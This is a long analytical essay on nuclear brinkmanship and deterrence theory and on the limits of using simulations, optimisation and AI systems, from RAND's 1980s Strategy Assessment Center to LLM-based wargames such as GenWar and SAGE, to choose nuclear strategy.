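This is the threat that leaves something to chance, which Schelling illustrates with a rowing boat in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). A companion won't believe a man who threatens to drown them both, but has a reason to start rowing if the man rocks the boat. To create such a risk, a government has to do something that leaves everyone less sure of keeping control, such as sending an armoured column towards a blockaded Berlin. It can't create one by announcing that it was 2 per cent ready for war yesterday and is 7 per cent ready today.

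Schelling also concluded that the risk should be the smallest one that deters, because any threat can fail for reasons unrelated to its size. The challenger may misunderstand it, already be committed, or want something the defender never imagined. The table assumes that 20 per cent of challengers will go ahead whatever the risk, and that the rest will decide based on their expected result.

| Chance of war after a challenge | Challenger's expected result | Challengers who go ahead | Defender's expected result | Defender's result in a search that always assumes 20% |
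|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +10 | 100% | −10 | −2 |
| 5% | +4.5 | 100% | −14.5 | −2.9 |
| 10% | −1 | 20% | −3.8 | −3.8 |
| 100% | −100 | 20% | −20 | −20 |

Of these four, a 10 per cent risk is best for the defender. Making war certain is worse for him than having no threat, and so is a 5 per cent risk, because it adds danger without deterring anyone.

In the last column, the adversary model does not respond to the risk. Every reduction in p improves the score, so the search sets p to zero, and the reported score rises from −3.8 to −2. With p at zero, the defender would lose 10 every time against the challengers in the table.

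A more responsive adversary model does not solve the problem if the score also rewards control, because, as Schelling put it, "it may degrade the threat to put too much safety in it". Suppose the designer subtracts one point for each percentage point of uncontrolled risk. Just above the 9.1 per cent threshold, the defender's expected result is about −3.6, and the penalty lowers the score to −12.7. At zero risk the score is −10, so the search again chooses zero, even though the model now correctly predicts that every challenger will go ahead.

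A government might reasonably choose zero risk and concede. If the risk is 10 per cent and one challenger in five is undeterred, 2 per cent of disputes end in war, compared with none at zero risk. But that is a policy decision, and here the designer has made it, perhaps without noticing, by adding a term for control.

The risk needed to deter the challenger also depends heavily on how bad war would be. If the challenger's loss from war is 5,000 instead of 100, any p above 10/5,010, about 0.2 per cent, is enough. Nuclear deterrence may therefore depend on risks too small for most simulations to measure well.

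Schelling's idea is still part of the policy debate. War Room, a US Army War College publication, applied it in August 2026 to deterring a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, extend it to machines, arguing that explicit nuclear threats backed by automated launch systems may be more credible than threats a leader could still decide not to carry out. They note that the Soviet Union deployed such a system during the Cold War. A perfectly reliable automated system would put the defender in the table's last row. It would deter everyone who could be deterred, and any challenge that still occurred would end in war.

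### Brinkmanship as an auction

Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, turned brinkmanship into a formal contest between two states. He defined a state's resolve as the largest risk of disaster it would run in order to prevail:

R = (w + s) ÷ (w + d)

Here w is the gain from winning, s the loss from submitting and d the loss from disaster. In the game above, the challenger gains 10 by winning and loses nothing by staying out, so his resolve is 10/110, or 9.1 per cent. The defender gains nothing new by winning but loses 10 by submitting, so his resolve is 10/100, or 10 per cent.

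If both sides knew these numbers, there would be no crisis, because the challenger would know that the defender would outlast him and that he would gain nothing by running any risk. But an error of two points in one of the challenger's values reverses the prediction. If the concession were worth 12 to him instead of 10, his resolve would be 12/112, or 10.7 per cent, and the defender would give way.

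Crises arise in Powell's model only when the states are unsure which of them is more resolute. He compares the contest to an auction in which the bids are risks. The state willing to accept the higher risk wins, but both run the risk reached when the loser gives up. In his example, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 per cent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 per cent runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent, because the added risk of holding out a little longer soon outweighs the better chance of winning. How far a state should go depends on its beliefs about the adversary and the adversary's beliefs about it, so a simulator has to include both sets of beliefs before it can score the strategy.

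Powell concluded that missile defences, unless extremely effective, would probably raise the risk of nuclear weapons striking the United States, because a protected United States would press harder in crises. A search could miss this effect if its casualty estimates held American behaviour fixed, because they would then include only the benefit of the defences.

More risk doesn't always deter better, though. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) models a defender deciding whether to fight a conventional war that could turn nuclear by accident. The danger makes war worse for the challenger, which strengthens deterrence, but it also makes the defender less willing to fight, which weakens it. Suppose a war that stays conventional is worth +1 to the challenger and −8 to the defender, conceding is worth −10 to the defender, and a nuclear exchange is worth −100 to each side.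 The challenger is then deterred only if the risk of an exchange is between about 1 and 2.2 per cent. Below that range, the challenger expects to gain even if the defender fights. Above it, the defender would rather concede than fight, and a challenger who knows this goes ahead.

Schram's model also partly supports the planner's interest in speed. Long, evenly matched wars leave more time for accidents, so states may act decisively to shorten them. He suggests this as one explanation for the Soviet Union's behaviour in Hungary in 1956.

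Other scholars doubt how much of this applies to real crises. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whose objections RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5* discusses, questions the common belief that great wars begin when leaders lose control of events. If he is right, p may be very small, and a search that removes it loses little. But deterrence depends on what leaders believe p to be. Powell reports that Trachtenberg, in his own work on the Cuban missile crisis, found that leading officials thought nuclear war could come without a deliberate decision and consciously manipulated that risk.

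*The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* argues that human emotions introduce chance in ways that contradict rational bargaining theory, which would make p hard for either government to set. *Threading the Needle* (2025) defends a more controlled kind of coercion, in which a state threatens a limited conventional success that it can achieve without crossing the escalation thresholds it has set. A state without such an option faces the trade-off between pressure and risk that Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, added to his earlier model. In the extended model, a challenger uses less military power the more likely it is that the defender is the more resolute side.

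### Why planners cannot look up the adversary's values

All these calculations need the adversary's values as inputs. Estimates based on speeches, arms purchases and past crises may be unreliable, because governments choose much of that behaviour with its effect on observers in mind.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational leaders would ever fight. War is costly, so under very broad conditions there should be a settlement that both sides prefer to it. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each of them 20. Fighting has an expected value of 30 for each state (half of 100, minus 20), so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than 30.

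Fearon found essentially two answers. One is that states may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain. The other is that they have private information about their strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it. In the example, a leader who privately thinks war would cost him only 5 will hold out for at least 45. A leader whose cost is 20 would also like 45, so he has a reason to sound like the first. Neither the adversary nor an analyst filling in an adversary model can rely on what either leader says. LLMs trained on leaders' public statements have the same problem, because those statements are part of the bargaining.

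*War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that wars are hard to forecast. If governments fight because of what they don't know about each other, they have already taken into account everything that both can observe, and an outside analyst can usually observe less than they can. Analysts may therefore get good at predicting crises but still do little better than chance at predicting which ones become wars.

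Even honest behaviour can be ambiguous. In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, Jervis (1978) examined how measures that make one state safer tend to make others less safe. Suppose that in some situation 90 per cent of expansionist states and 80 per cent of frightened ones would build missiles. An analyst who initially thought a state equally likely to be either type would, after seeing it build missiles, put the chance that it was expansionist at 53 per cent. The type of state matters because a firm threat may stop an expansionist state but convince a frightened one that an attack is coming.

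Jervis argued that the security dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones, since a state can then protect itself without seeming to prepare for war. Cooperation is also more likely when being exploited does little harm and when each side expects the other to cooperate. A designer can write these conditions into a simulation, but the adversary's fear will still depend partly on the strategy being tested, so no one can set its value before the search begins.

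### The crises that never happened

Planners cannot easily get round these problems by counting how often threats have worked in the past, because scholars have done this for decades without agreeing. Some argued that there were virtually no solid cases of success, according to Fearon's *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002).

Fearon blamed the way cases get into the data. Before starting a dispute, a challenger looks at the defender's strength and interests. If the defender seems certain to fight, most challengers don't start one, and there is no crisis to record. Those who go ahead anyway are unusually determined, and a further threat is unlikely to stop them. Threats made after an initial challenge therefore tend to fail in the cases where they are relatively most credible.

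Suppose there are 100 possible disputes in which the defender's commitment is obvious and 100 in which it is doubtful. Only 10 challengers test the obvious commitment, and a threat stops 2 of them. Sixty test the doubtful one, and a threat stops 30. A dataset of crises would show that threats succeeded 20 per cent of the time when the commitment was obvious and 50 per cent when it was doubtful. Yet the state with the obvious commitment kept what it wanted in 92 of 100 disputes, while the state with the doubtful commitment did so in only 70. An adversary model fitted to those crises would make obvious commitments look counterproductive.

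One partial remedy is to model the challenger's and defender's decisions together. Signorino and Tarar (2006) did this for a set of deterrence cases, and their model correctly classified more than 96 per cent of the potential attackers' actions and more than 93 per cent of the outcomes. They also found that the chance of success did not rise or fall steadily with many of the usual variables, contrary to an assumption of standard statistical methods. The percentages measure how well the model fits known cases, not how well it would predict a future nuclear crisis, and the model can only be fitted to recorded disputes.

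The most important threats in nuclear strategy are the least likely to appear in such data. No state has tested whether the United States would answer a massive attack with full retaliation. Powell quotes the political scientist Richard Betts, who warned that it is easy only in hindsight to assume that deterrence guaranteed a peaceful end to the Cold War's crises. The early crises over Berlin and Cuba looked much more dangerous to the people in them.

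### Wars too rare to count

Simulation avoids the shortage of historical cases by producing as many crises as the computer has time for. But if a strategy carries a 0.2 per cent risk of war, doubling the number of runs from 500 to 1,000 only lowers the chance of seeing no war from 37 per cent to

0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.135

or 13.5 per cent. Among 1,000 such strategies, about 135 would finish their runs with a perfect record. A score that puts heavy weight on avoiding war would move those strategies towards the top, although they were no safer than the rest.

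Simulations can also mislead about which of two strategies is safer. If one strategy has a 0.4 per cent risk of war and another has a 0.2 per cent risk, the first is twice as dangerous. After 1,000 runs of each, there is still about a 27 per cent chance that the more dangerous strategy will have produced no more wars than the safer one.

A million runs would solve this problem by producing about 2,000 wars, which would narrow the estimate to roughly 0.19 to 0.21 per cent. But the estimate depends on the designers' assumptions about how often a radar operator makes a mistake and how much humiliation the opposing leader will accept. If another defensible model of the adversary gives a risk of 2 per cent, a million runs of each model would make both estimates precise but would not show which is closer to the true risk.

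History is little help in choosing between them. If nuclear powers had been through 20 comparable crises without a nuclear war, that record would still be consistent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a risk of nuclear war as high as about 14 per cent per crisis. Schelling illustrated the point with Russian roulette, where surviving one turn is no reason to think the game is safe.

### The winner's score

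Random errors in the scores also tend to make the highest-scoring strategy look better than it is. If ten strategies are each truly worth 50 points and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 10, the scores will be right on average, but the highest of the ten will average about 65. With 1,000 equally good strategies, the highest will average about 82.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that this happens even when every individual estimate is unbiased. Anyone who takes the winner's score at face value should expect to be disappointed. In this example, a wider search makes the disappointment larger, because 1,000 strategies offer more chances of a lucky error than ten. A planner who sees 82 instead of 65 might conclude that the bigger search had found a better strategy.

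The optimizer's curse is weaker when some strategies are much better than others. Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* confirmed that the expected disappointment falls as the true values move further apart. A search can therefore reject terrible plans fairly reliably and still rank the best ones poorly. This is a problem because the final choice in a crisis will usually be between plans that all look reasonable.

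The curse also favours strategies that the simulator scores less accurately. Suppose a familiar strategy has a true value of 55 and an unfamiliar one has a true value of 50, and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 5 for the first and 20 for the second. The unfamiliar strategy will score higher about 40 per cent of the time. In nuclear planning, the errors are likely to be largest for strategies without precedent, including limited nuclear use.

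### Four repairs and their limits

The standard remedy for the optimizer's curse is to shrink each estimate towards the average. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler did this with hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as did a similar paper a year later. The amount of shrinkage depends on how widely the true values vary compared with the size of the errors. If planners think the strategies' true values average 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and the errors have a standard deviation of 10, they should keep only a fifth of each strategy's lead over the average. A score of 82 then becomes about 56.

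Shrinking can change the ranking too. With the same spread of true values, a well-understood strategy that scores 65 with an error of 5 shrinks to about 57, while a poorly understood one that scores 80 with an error of 20 shrinks to about 52. Shrinking improves the estimates and takes very little computation, but someone has to estimate the size of the errors, and nobody learns the true value of a nuclear strategy that was never used. Shrinking also doesn't remove an error that all the strategies share. If the simulated adversary is too timid, every threat will look better than it should, and so will the average towards which the scores shrink.

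To deal with a shared error, planners can test strategies against an ensemble, a set of different adversary models, and then choose between them in several ways. The table below gives invented scores for three strategies against an adversary who yields to pressure, one who weighs gains and losses, and one who fears an attack. The last column gives each strategy's largest regret, which is the furthest its score falls below the best score against the same adversary.

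| Strategy | Cautious adversary | Calculating adversary | Frightened adversary | Average | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | 95 | 60 | −5 | 50 | −5 | 40 |
| Firm defence | 60 | 50 | 30 | 47 | 30 | 35 |
| Concession | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 60 |

The ultimatum has the best average score, but this ranking depends on how much weight each adversary gets. If the first two adversaries have equal weights, firm defence overtakes the ultimatum once the frightened adversary's weight exceeds 39 per cent. The ensemble is still useful because it shows that the ultimatum goes badly wrong against a frightened adversary, which a single model might have hidden. However, if the ensemble's models all come from similar data or the same LLM, they may repeat the same mistake.

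Minimax chooses the strategy whose worst result is least bad, so it doesn't need the weights. Here that strategy is concession. Minimax works very well in games where one side's gain is always the other's loss, because the adversary cannot gain by guessing the strategy. A nuclear crisis is not such a game, because both sides can lose. In the credibility game, the worst challenger for the defender is one who cannot be deterred and goes ahead whatever the risk. The best value of p against him is zero, so choosing by minimax means giving up the deterrent, just as choosing by the score for control did.

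Robust decision making is the most developed of these approaches. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes it as a way to stress-test strategies over many plausible futures, using computers to find where each strategy fails rather than to predict what will happen. It grew out of work that Lempert and Popper began at RAND in the early 1990s, after RAND's earlier multiscenario analysis of military plans. The aim is to find actions that perform reasonably well compared with the alternatives, whatever happens. If planners measure this by regret, the method selects firm defence, which never scores more than 35 points below the best option.

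This handles the single-model problem better than a simple average does, because planners can see which assumptions a strategy depends on without having to agree on a probability for each one. However, the method is usually applied to problems that are easier in one respect, because no adversary is trying to anticipate the government's plan. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025), for example, applies it to climate change. In a nuclear crisis, planners would have to include adversaries who know that the government prefers robust strategies and who choose their demands accordingly.

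*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) raises a further, philosophical objection by asking whether robust choices seem sensible only because people implicitly rely on the probabilities that the method is meant to avoid. The list of adversaries shows how this could happen. Suppose a planner adds a fourth, who treats every concession as an invitation to demand more, and against whom concession scores −40 and firm defence 40. Minimax then switches from concession to firm defence. Before using any of these methods, someone has to decide whether that adversary is plausible enough to include, which seems hard to do without some view of how likely he is.

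## Systems built for planners, from RAND in the 1980s to today

In the early 1980s, RAND built an automated wargame for the Pentagon in a project called the Rand Strategy Assessment Center. The game could simulate a conflict from a Soviet invasion of Iran to general nuclear war without a human player. RAND had to decide which adversaries to include, so it wrote several versions of the Soviet leadership and ran the same crisis against each. The builders also described in unusual detail what they thought such a system should not be used for.

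### A complaint about missile duels

The project grew out of dissatisfaction with the calculations behind assured destruction. *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center* (Davis and Winnefeld, 1983) traces it to a 1978 meeting of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. Fritz Ermarth, a participant, had argued that American analysts thought in terms of a single crushing response to an attack, while Soviet planners thought about fighting a war, with its surprises, faulty information and broken communications. If so, American estimates of damage to Soviet cities were a poor guide to what would deter Soviet leaders, because deterrence depended on how those leaders saw the threat.

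The board recommended research into new methods. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon's director of net assessment, took the lead. In 1979 the Pentagon asked for proposals, noting that analysts usually calculated the expected damage to a fixed set of targets, and that it was "not clear" how this figure related to the aims of deterring attack, preventing coercion and ending a war on good terms.

Planners already had human wargames, which were slow and covered one scenario at a time, and computer models, which left out most of what leaders worry about. In *Automated War Gaming*, Shukiar (1985) adds that a human team cannot reliably say what it would have done in different circumstances, because it has already played the game once.

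The Pentagon wanted a method that combined human judgement with computer models. RAND went further and proposed programs that could replace the human players, because people took too long, lost interest after a few repetitions and disliked playing under the tight rules that an experiment needs. The idea was controversial at first.

### Red, Blue and everyone else

The system had four main programs, which RAND called agents. The Red Agent made decisions for the Soviet Union and the Blue Agent for the United States. The Scenario Agent, later renamed the Green Agent, handled other countries. The Force Agent was the adjudicator, tracking military forces and working out the results of combat.

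RAND demonstrated an early version in January 1981. Its Red Agent described the state of the world with 15 measures, such as the place and level of the fighting, and stored a list of situations, each with an action its developers had chosen in advance. In a new situation, the program took the action listed for the closest match. Davis (1984) calls this first version "essentially a black box" in *Rand's Experience in Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Military-Political War Gaming*. Its quick, plausible decisions were enough to persuade officials to continue. *Design for an Advanced Red Agent for the Rand Strategy Assessment Center* (Steeb and Gillogly, 1983) then proposed developing a better one in stages.

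The later agents worked from written rules that an analyst could read and change. They also followed "analytic war plans", branching plans that human specialists prepared in advance with maps, intelligence estimates and trial games. A plan for invading Iran, for example, would set out what to do if American troops arrived early. The agents could choose between plans, fill in details and switch when a plan failed, but they could not invent a strategy that no specialist had written. In this respect the system was much more limited than reinforcement learning, which can find moves its designers never considered, but it was also less likely to recommend a move that worked only because of a flaw in the simulator.

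The Scenario Agent was cruder. It determined whether an ally would grant the use of its bases, ask for help or join the war. An analyst could assign each country a type of behaviour, such as the "reluctant ally", which was slow to cooperate unless its own interests were plainly involved. Davis and Winnefeld's team needed only enough detail to give the superpowers a realistic setting, so they did not try to model the politics of the French cabinet. That level of detail may be adequate for a conventional campaign, but it is thin for nuclear deterrence, where the cohesion of an alliance can be one of the main things at stake.

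A game usually ran for 10 to 30 superpower moves. The rules determined whether the crisis spread, so the scenario was a result of the game. To reproduce the Pentagon's official planning scenario, an analyst therefore had to find assumptions about Soviet, American and allied behaviour that would lead to it. Some of the team called the system an "assumptions trap" for this reason.

### Ivans and Sams

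Specialists on the Soviet Union disagreed about how its leaders would behave, so RAND wrote rival sets of rules instead of making the specialists settle on a best estimate. It called the Soviet versions Ivans and the American ones Sams. The developers rated each Ivan on qualities such as willingness to take risks, patience, opinion of American resolve and readiness to accept heavy losses, then wrote rules to match those ratings.

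Ivan 1 was willing to take risks and contemptuous of the United States. Ivan 2 was more cautious. The same signal could therefore work on one and fail on the other. If the United States put its forces on worldwide alert, Ivan 2 might take alarm and change his plans, whereas Ivan 1 might see the alert as timid and press on. Ivan 1 would take the deployment of American forces to the region more seriously than the alert.

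RAND also rejected the common practice of testing plans against a single worst-case enemy. No one Soviet behaviour would be worst in every situation, and Davis and Winnefeld thought a supposedly worst-case Ivan would probably be a peculiar hybrid. They suspected two to four well-chosen Ivans would cover a much wider range of possibilities, but admitted they could not yet prove it.

The agents could also be wrong about each other. Before adopting a plan, the Red Agent tested it in a "look-ahead". The program saved the current state of the world, ran events forward using Red's picture of Blue, recorded the result and restored the saved state. If Red's picture was wrong, the forecast was wrong too. An Ivan that expected a docile Sam could revise that assumption after meeting resistance, but Shukiar notes that it could also overreact and assume a more extreme opponent than it faced.

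This let the system represent credibility. A threat affected Red's choice through Red's beliefs about Blue, so a strong American force could fail to deter an Ivan who thought the United States would never use it. The authors' rules still determined the size of this effect, so a run in which a worldwide alert frightened Ivan 2 was not new evidence about Soviet leaders.

### How a model leader chose

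The most ambitious part of the system modelled the decisions of presidents and general secretaries. *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986) describes how to build such a model. The analyst began with a short essay on the leader's temperament and view of the world, filled in a checklist on matters such as willingness to use nuclear weapons, and sketched decision trees for a few critical moments. The analyst then turned this material into many if-then rules. Under one simple rule, a particular version of Ivan, the simulated Soviet leader, treated NATO mobilisation as warning of a conventional war in Europe.

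When events contradicted the current plan's assumptions, the model went through a fixed series of steps. It assessed the situation, revised its estimate of the opponent and projected what would happen if nothing changed. It then decided how far to escalate or de-escalate, chose its objectives and a strategy for reaching them, and tested the resulting plan by projecting its results. It tried plans in an order set by the rules and adopted the first that passed.

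Suppose an Ivan who prefers small steps invades Iran and finds American troops in the way. He might first test a plan for a quick conventional victory. If every look-ahead predicts failure, he would probably stop with partial gains instead of considering nuclear weapons or a war in Europe. Another Ivan could have escalation next on his list of plans. If no plan on the list passed its test, the program reported the problem to its human operator.

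RAND avoided a search for the best plan. Davis and colleagues thought testing every plan to find the "best" one might be very difficult, because turning vague and conflicting goals into rules for action is notoriously hard for people, "much less computers". They added that real leaders do not usually compare many options either. So the best-known machine for exploring nuclear strategy in the 1980s had no single score to maximise. But the order in which an Ivan tried its plans, and the standard a plan had to meet, still contained judgements about how much risk a gain was worth. A reader could find those judgements in the rules, one at a time, which is harder with a trained neural network.

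Davis and colleagues limited the models to large crises between the superpowers. They excluded ordinary peacetime decisions and every kind of crisis that had occurred since 1945 except the Cuban Missile Crisis. They also left out the short-term and personal political pressures on leaders, though they acknowledged that these can dominate real decisions. This is a large omission even for Cuba, because Kennedy kept his promise to remove the missiles from Turkey secret partly because of how allies and American voters would have taken it.

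### Too many scenarios

The Pentagon paid for automation mainly to compare many scenarios. In 1981 RAND asked roughly 50 analysts, officials and officers how they might use the system. Most wanted answers to "what if" questions, such as what difference a new capability would make, or which assumptions a conclusion depended on.

The number of possible games grew very quickly. Davis and Winnefeld estimated how many versions of each factor a working group might want in order to study a war that began in the Persian Gulf region.

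| What varies | Minimum | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Opening scenario | 1 | 4 or more |
| Soviet behaviour | 2 | 4 |
| US behaviour | 2 | 4 |
| Allied behaviour | 2 | 8 |
| Behaviour of states in the region | 4 | 8 |
| Military forces | 3 | 100 |
| Battle outcomes | 20 | 100 |
| Weather, luck and the rest | 3 | 10 |
| All combinations | 5,760 | about 410 million |

They expected to run at most two to four games a day. At that rate, the minimum study would have taken four to eight years without a day off. Restarting games part-way through and skipping those with a predictable result might cut the work to a third, and random sampling might cut it by a further factor of three to ten. The minimum study would then have taken between seven weeks and eleven months, but the preferred study was not feasible.

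RAND judged the results by three measures. The first was whether the Soviet Union had been deterred from attacking or from pursuing its larger aims. The second was whether the United States had kept the conflict within the limits it wanted while still being able to escalate effectively. The third covered territory, casualties, alliances and the other results of the fighting. These measures overlap with the aims in a modern objective function but omit speed. Davis and Winnefeld proposed a bar chart showing how often each outcome occurred, from a deterred Soviet Union through a divided Iran to general nuclear war, rather than combining the measures into one number. A planner could then see how those frequencies changed when the United States had a larger rapid deployment force.

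Such a chart looks like a forecast, but its builders warned that reading it as one could be dangerous. The bars show averages over several adversary models, so their heights depend partly on how many games use each Ivan. If the United States deters Ivan 1 in 30 per cent of games and Ivan 2 in 70 per cent, the overall success rate is 50 per cent when each Ivan is used in half the games, but 40 per cent when Ivan 1 is used in three-quarters of them.

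The chart is more useful for finding combinations that go wrong. Davis and Winnefeld imagined a cautious Ivan 2 facing a Sam that pushed hard and early. The results might split, with the Soviet Union either deterred at the outset or quickly drawn into a war it could not back out of. An average would hide this split. Even a planner who didn't trust the percentages would have good reason, after seeing the split, to ask whether a firm opening move left the other side a way out.

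In 1982, RAND ran a small set of illustrative games that began with a Soviet move against Iran and varied the American forces, the behaviour of other states and other assumptions. In one game with a different American force posture, the Soviet side called off its invasion because American troops arrived so quickly. Other games ended with Iran partitioned, and the set also included a path to nuclear war. The team used crude force assumptions and ran too few games to support firm conclusions about strategy, but the games showed that changing one input could change the whole course of a crisis.

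### Judging a model without experts

Most expert systems of the period copied the rules of people who were demonstrably good at something, such as diagnosing infections. Davis pointed out in 1984 that nobody had fought a nuclear war, or even a modern war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, so developers had no one whose rules they could copy with confidence and no easy way to measure the system's performance. In *Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Gaming and Simulation* (1988), Davis still described a field with no acknowledged experts and no experimental data.

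His team therefore chose more modest tests for the models of national leaders. The programs had to run properly and explain their decisions. They should usually do as well as experienced people running a human wargame, consider the factors that former policymakers thought important, and reach decisions in a way that reviewers found reasonably realistic. They should also help analysts see where they disagreed.

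By April 1986, Davis and colleagues thought that the prototypes had met the last three of these tests, though they acknowledged that this was a subjective judgement. They thought so partly because the discussion of escalation in the human games they had watched was much less sophisticated than outsiders often assumed. They also wrote that it would be "silly to attempt true 'validation'" of a prototype, and that no one had yet used the leader models in an applied study.

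I think the tests were reasonable for a tool meant to sharpen arguments, but passing them would not show that an Ivan behaved like the Soviet leadership.

 American players in a wargame were guessing about Soviet leaders too, and a model that matched them could have matched their mistakes.

Human intervention was part of the design from the start. The 1982 version needed four or five operators and a supervising analyst, who could correct errors, overrule an agent or take its place. People could play Blue against an automated Red, or the reverse. In *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis*, Bennett and Davis (1984) reported that learning to combine people and machines well raised some very challenging issues. Davis and colleagues did not expect the leader models always to be sensible, and thought it quite reasonable for an analyst to override some of their outputs and even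 find them funny.

Letting an analyst overrule Red is a sound way to run a seminar, but it complicates a comparison of strategies. If the analyst intervenes in some games and not in others, the results partly reflect the analyst's preferences. A careful study would have to record each intervention and apply the same rule for intervening to every strategy.

Davis and Winnefeld, builders of the most elaborate system of its time, listed its proper and improper uses. Planners could use it to draw out assumptions, check the logic of a plan and find risks they had missed. They should not use it to predict events in detail, develop plans automatically, overawe senior officials or prove one strategy superior to another. Davis and Winnefeld rejected the idea of an "answer machine" and worried that, without professional standards, officials would face a flood of self-serving studies that contradicted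 each other.

### What became of the RAND system

RAND hoped the government would take over the system and run it in a permanent centre with 35 to 50 staff, perhaps under a general or a senior civilian. The centre would test war plans and proposed forces. Davis and Winnefeld thought new administrations often reversed their predecessors' policies and then spent years returning to them, and the centre might also have let each administration try out changes in strategy before making them.

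The software reached government users as the RAND Strategy Assessment System. By 1985 analysts had used parts of it to study the defence of NATO. In *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents*, Davis (1989) used Red Agents with different mindsets to examine flexible response, NATO's policy of keeping a range of conventional and nuclear replies to a Soviet attack. A 1990 RAND note focuses on a lower level of command and describes models of how theatre commanders would carry out their plans.

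The clearest public evidence of official interest comes from the Joint Staff, which supports the most senior American military officers. In *Adapting the RAND Strategy Assessment System to Force Assessment Studies*, Howe, Shlapak and Jones (1991) describe a trial in the Joint Staff's Capabilities Assessment Division to test whether the system could be adjusted to agree with the models and games the division already used, and whether it would be useful there. They concluded that it was valuable for many of the division's assessments.

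Agreement with existing models would have made the system easier to adopt, but those models had not been tested against a nuclear war either. The division assessed military forces, and judging whether a force could carry out its tasks is a much narrower job than choosing what a president should threaten.

Paul Davis, who had directed the centre, returned to the subject three decades later. In *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling*, Davis and Bracken (2022) argue that AI should help players understand how an adversary might see a conflict while working with uncertain and mistaken information. They want models to allow both for escalation to a catastrophe that nobody wins and for wars with winners and losers. The Ivans had a similar purpose, though modern software could supply many more of them.

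### SCEPTER and the return of the search

Speed is the most obvious change since the 1980s. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, designed its SCEPTER programme to generate courses of action by machine and explore far more of them than a human staff could. Its simplified models are meant to represent up to 10,000 separate actors and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than real time.

At those speeds, simulating a 30-day crisis would take between 26 seconds and a little over four minutes. A single computer could finish RAND's minimum set of 5,760 games in two to 17 days. The preferred set of 410 million games would take 1,000 computers about four months at the higher speed. The practical limit that forced RAND to choose its scenarios carefully has largely gone, at least in theory.

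SCEPTER comes much closer than RAND's system to searching for the highest-scoring strategy. It scores plans on quantifiable measures in a fast simulator and passes the promising ones to slower simulators that planners already trust. People then review the results. The slower simulators are a good safeguard against the optimizer's curse, because a separate simulator is unlikely to repeat an error that inflated a plan's score in the fast one.

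The check is weaker where both simulators make the same assumption. Two models may represent aircraft and missiles differently and still assume that an enemy commander fights on until his forces are gone. A plan that would frighten a real government into using nuclear weapons could then pass both tests. The fast model also determines which plans reach the second stage, so if it undervalues a patient strategy, the second model may never get to evaluate that strategy more fairly.

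DARPA's description shows what the agency wanted its contractors to build, but not whether the resulting plans are better than those of experienced officers. There seems to be no published comparison of the two. SCEPTER is also a programme for military planning in general, so success in planning a conventional campaign would be weak evidence of how well it handles nuclear threats.

### GenWar and SAGE

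The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a research centre that works for the American armed forces, has taken a different approach with two systems based on large language models (LLMs). In GenWar, a user makes a request in ordinary language and an LLM translates it into instructions for a physics-based simulation, which calculates things like movement, detection and damage. A planner would no longer need a specialist to set up each run to try a different deployment.

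This division of labour is sensible because LLMs are good at interpreting requests and established simulations are better at ballistics. The weak point is translating the request into instructions for the simulation. If a planner asks for a blockade, someone has to specify which ships to stop, how far to pursue them and when to fire. An LLM could fill in those details without the planner noticing, and the simulation would then produce precise results for a slightly different blockade from the one the planner intended. In a nuclear crisis, the order about when to fire may matter more than any of the physical effects the simulation calculates.

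SAGE gives LLMs a much larger part, letting them play leaders and adversaries and also adjudicate. It can run political games with few or no people and include the bluffing and bargaining that a physics-based simulation leaves out. Using LLMs in all these roles also removes several checks at once. If the same model, or closely related ones, plays both governments and rules on the results, a mistaken idea about escalation can affect the threat, the reply and the judgement of what happened.

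The developers say that the goal is not to find "the answer", which is very close to RAND's warning about an answer machine. They also say that play without people "loves to go off the rails". That is a practical objection to running thousands of unattended games and trusting the totals, because a person can notice that one game has become absurd but will not read thousands of transcripts. A filter could remove the strangest games automatically, but somebody would have to define what counts as absurd, and a rule that threw out every unexpected nuclear attack might hide the danger that planners most needed to see.

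Public accounts of GenWar and SAGE describe what the systems are for and how they work. They include no record of forecasts checked against events, and no evidence that a government has based a nuclear policy on the systems' results.

### Ender's Foundry and Project Grant

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy made simulation and deterrence explicit priorities. One of its projects, Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up the development and use of AI-enabled simulation. Another, Project Grant, is meant to move deterrence from static postures to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results".

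A static posture might be a submarine force that is always at sea, whatever an adversary does. Dynamic pressure presumably means changing deployments, exercises or other signals in response to the adversary's behaviour, and interpretable results would let officials see what effect each change had. The idea has some appeal because a government that watches how an adversary reacts may learn that the adversary has misunderstood a signal, and correct the misunderstanding before a crisis.

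But successful deterrence may produce no reaction to measure, so a program designed to detect results could shift towards compellence and favor actions that provoke a response. It might record the withdrawal of some ships as a success and miss the adversary's decision to build more missiles. The adversary could also stage a withdrawal once it understood what the program rewarded. The strategy's short description of Project Grant does not explain how the project would handle these problems, or say that it will choose nuclear strategy.

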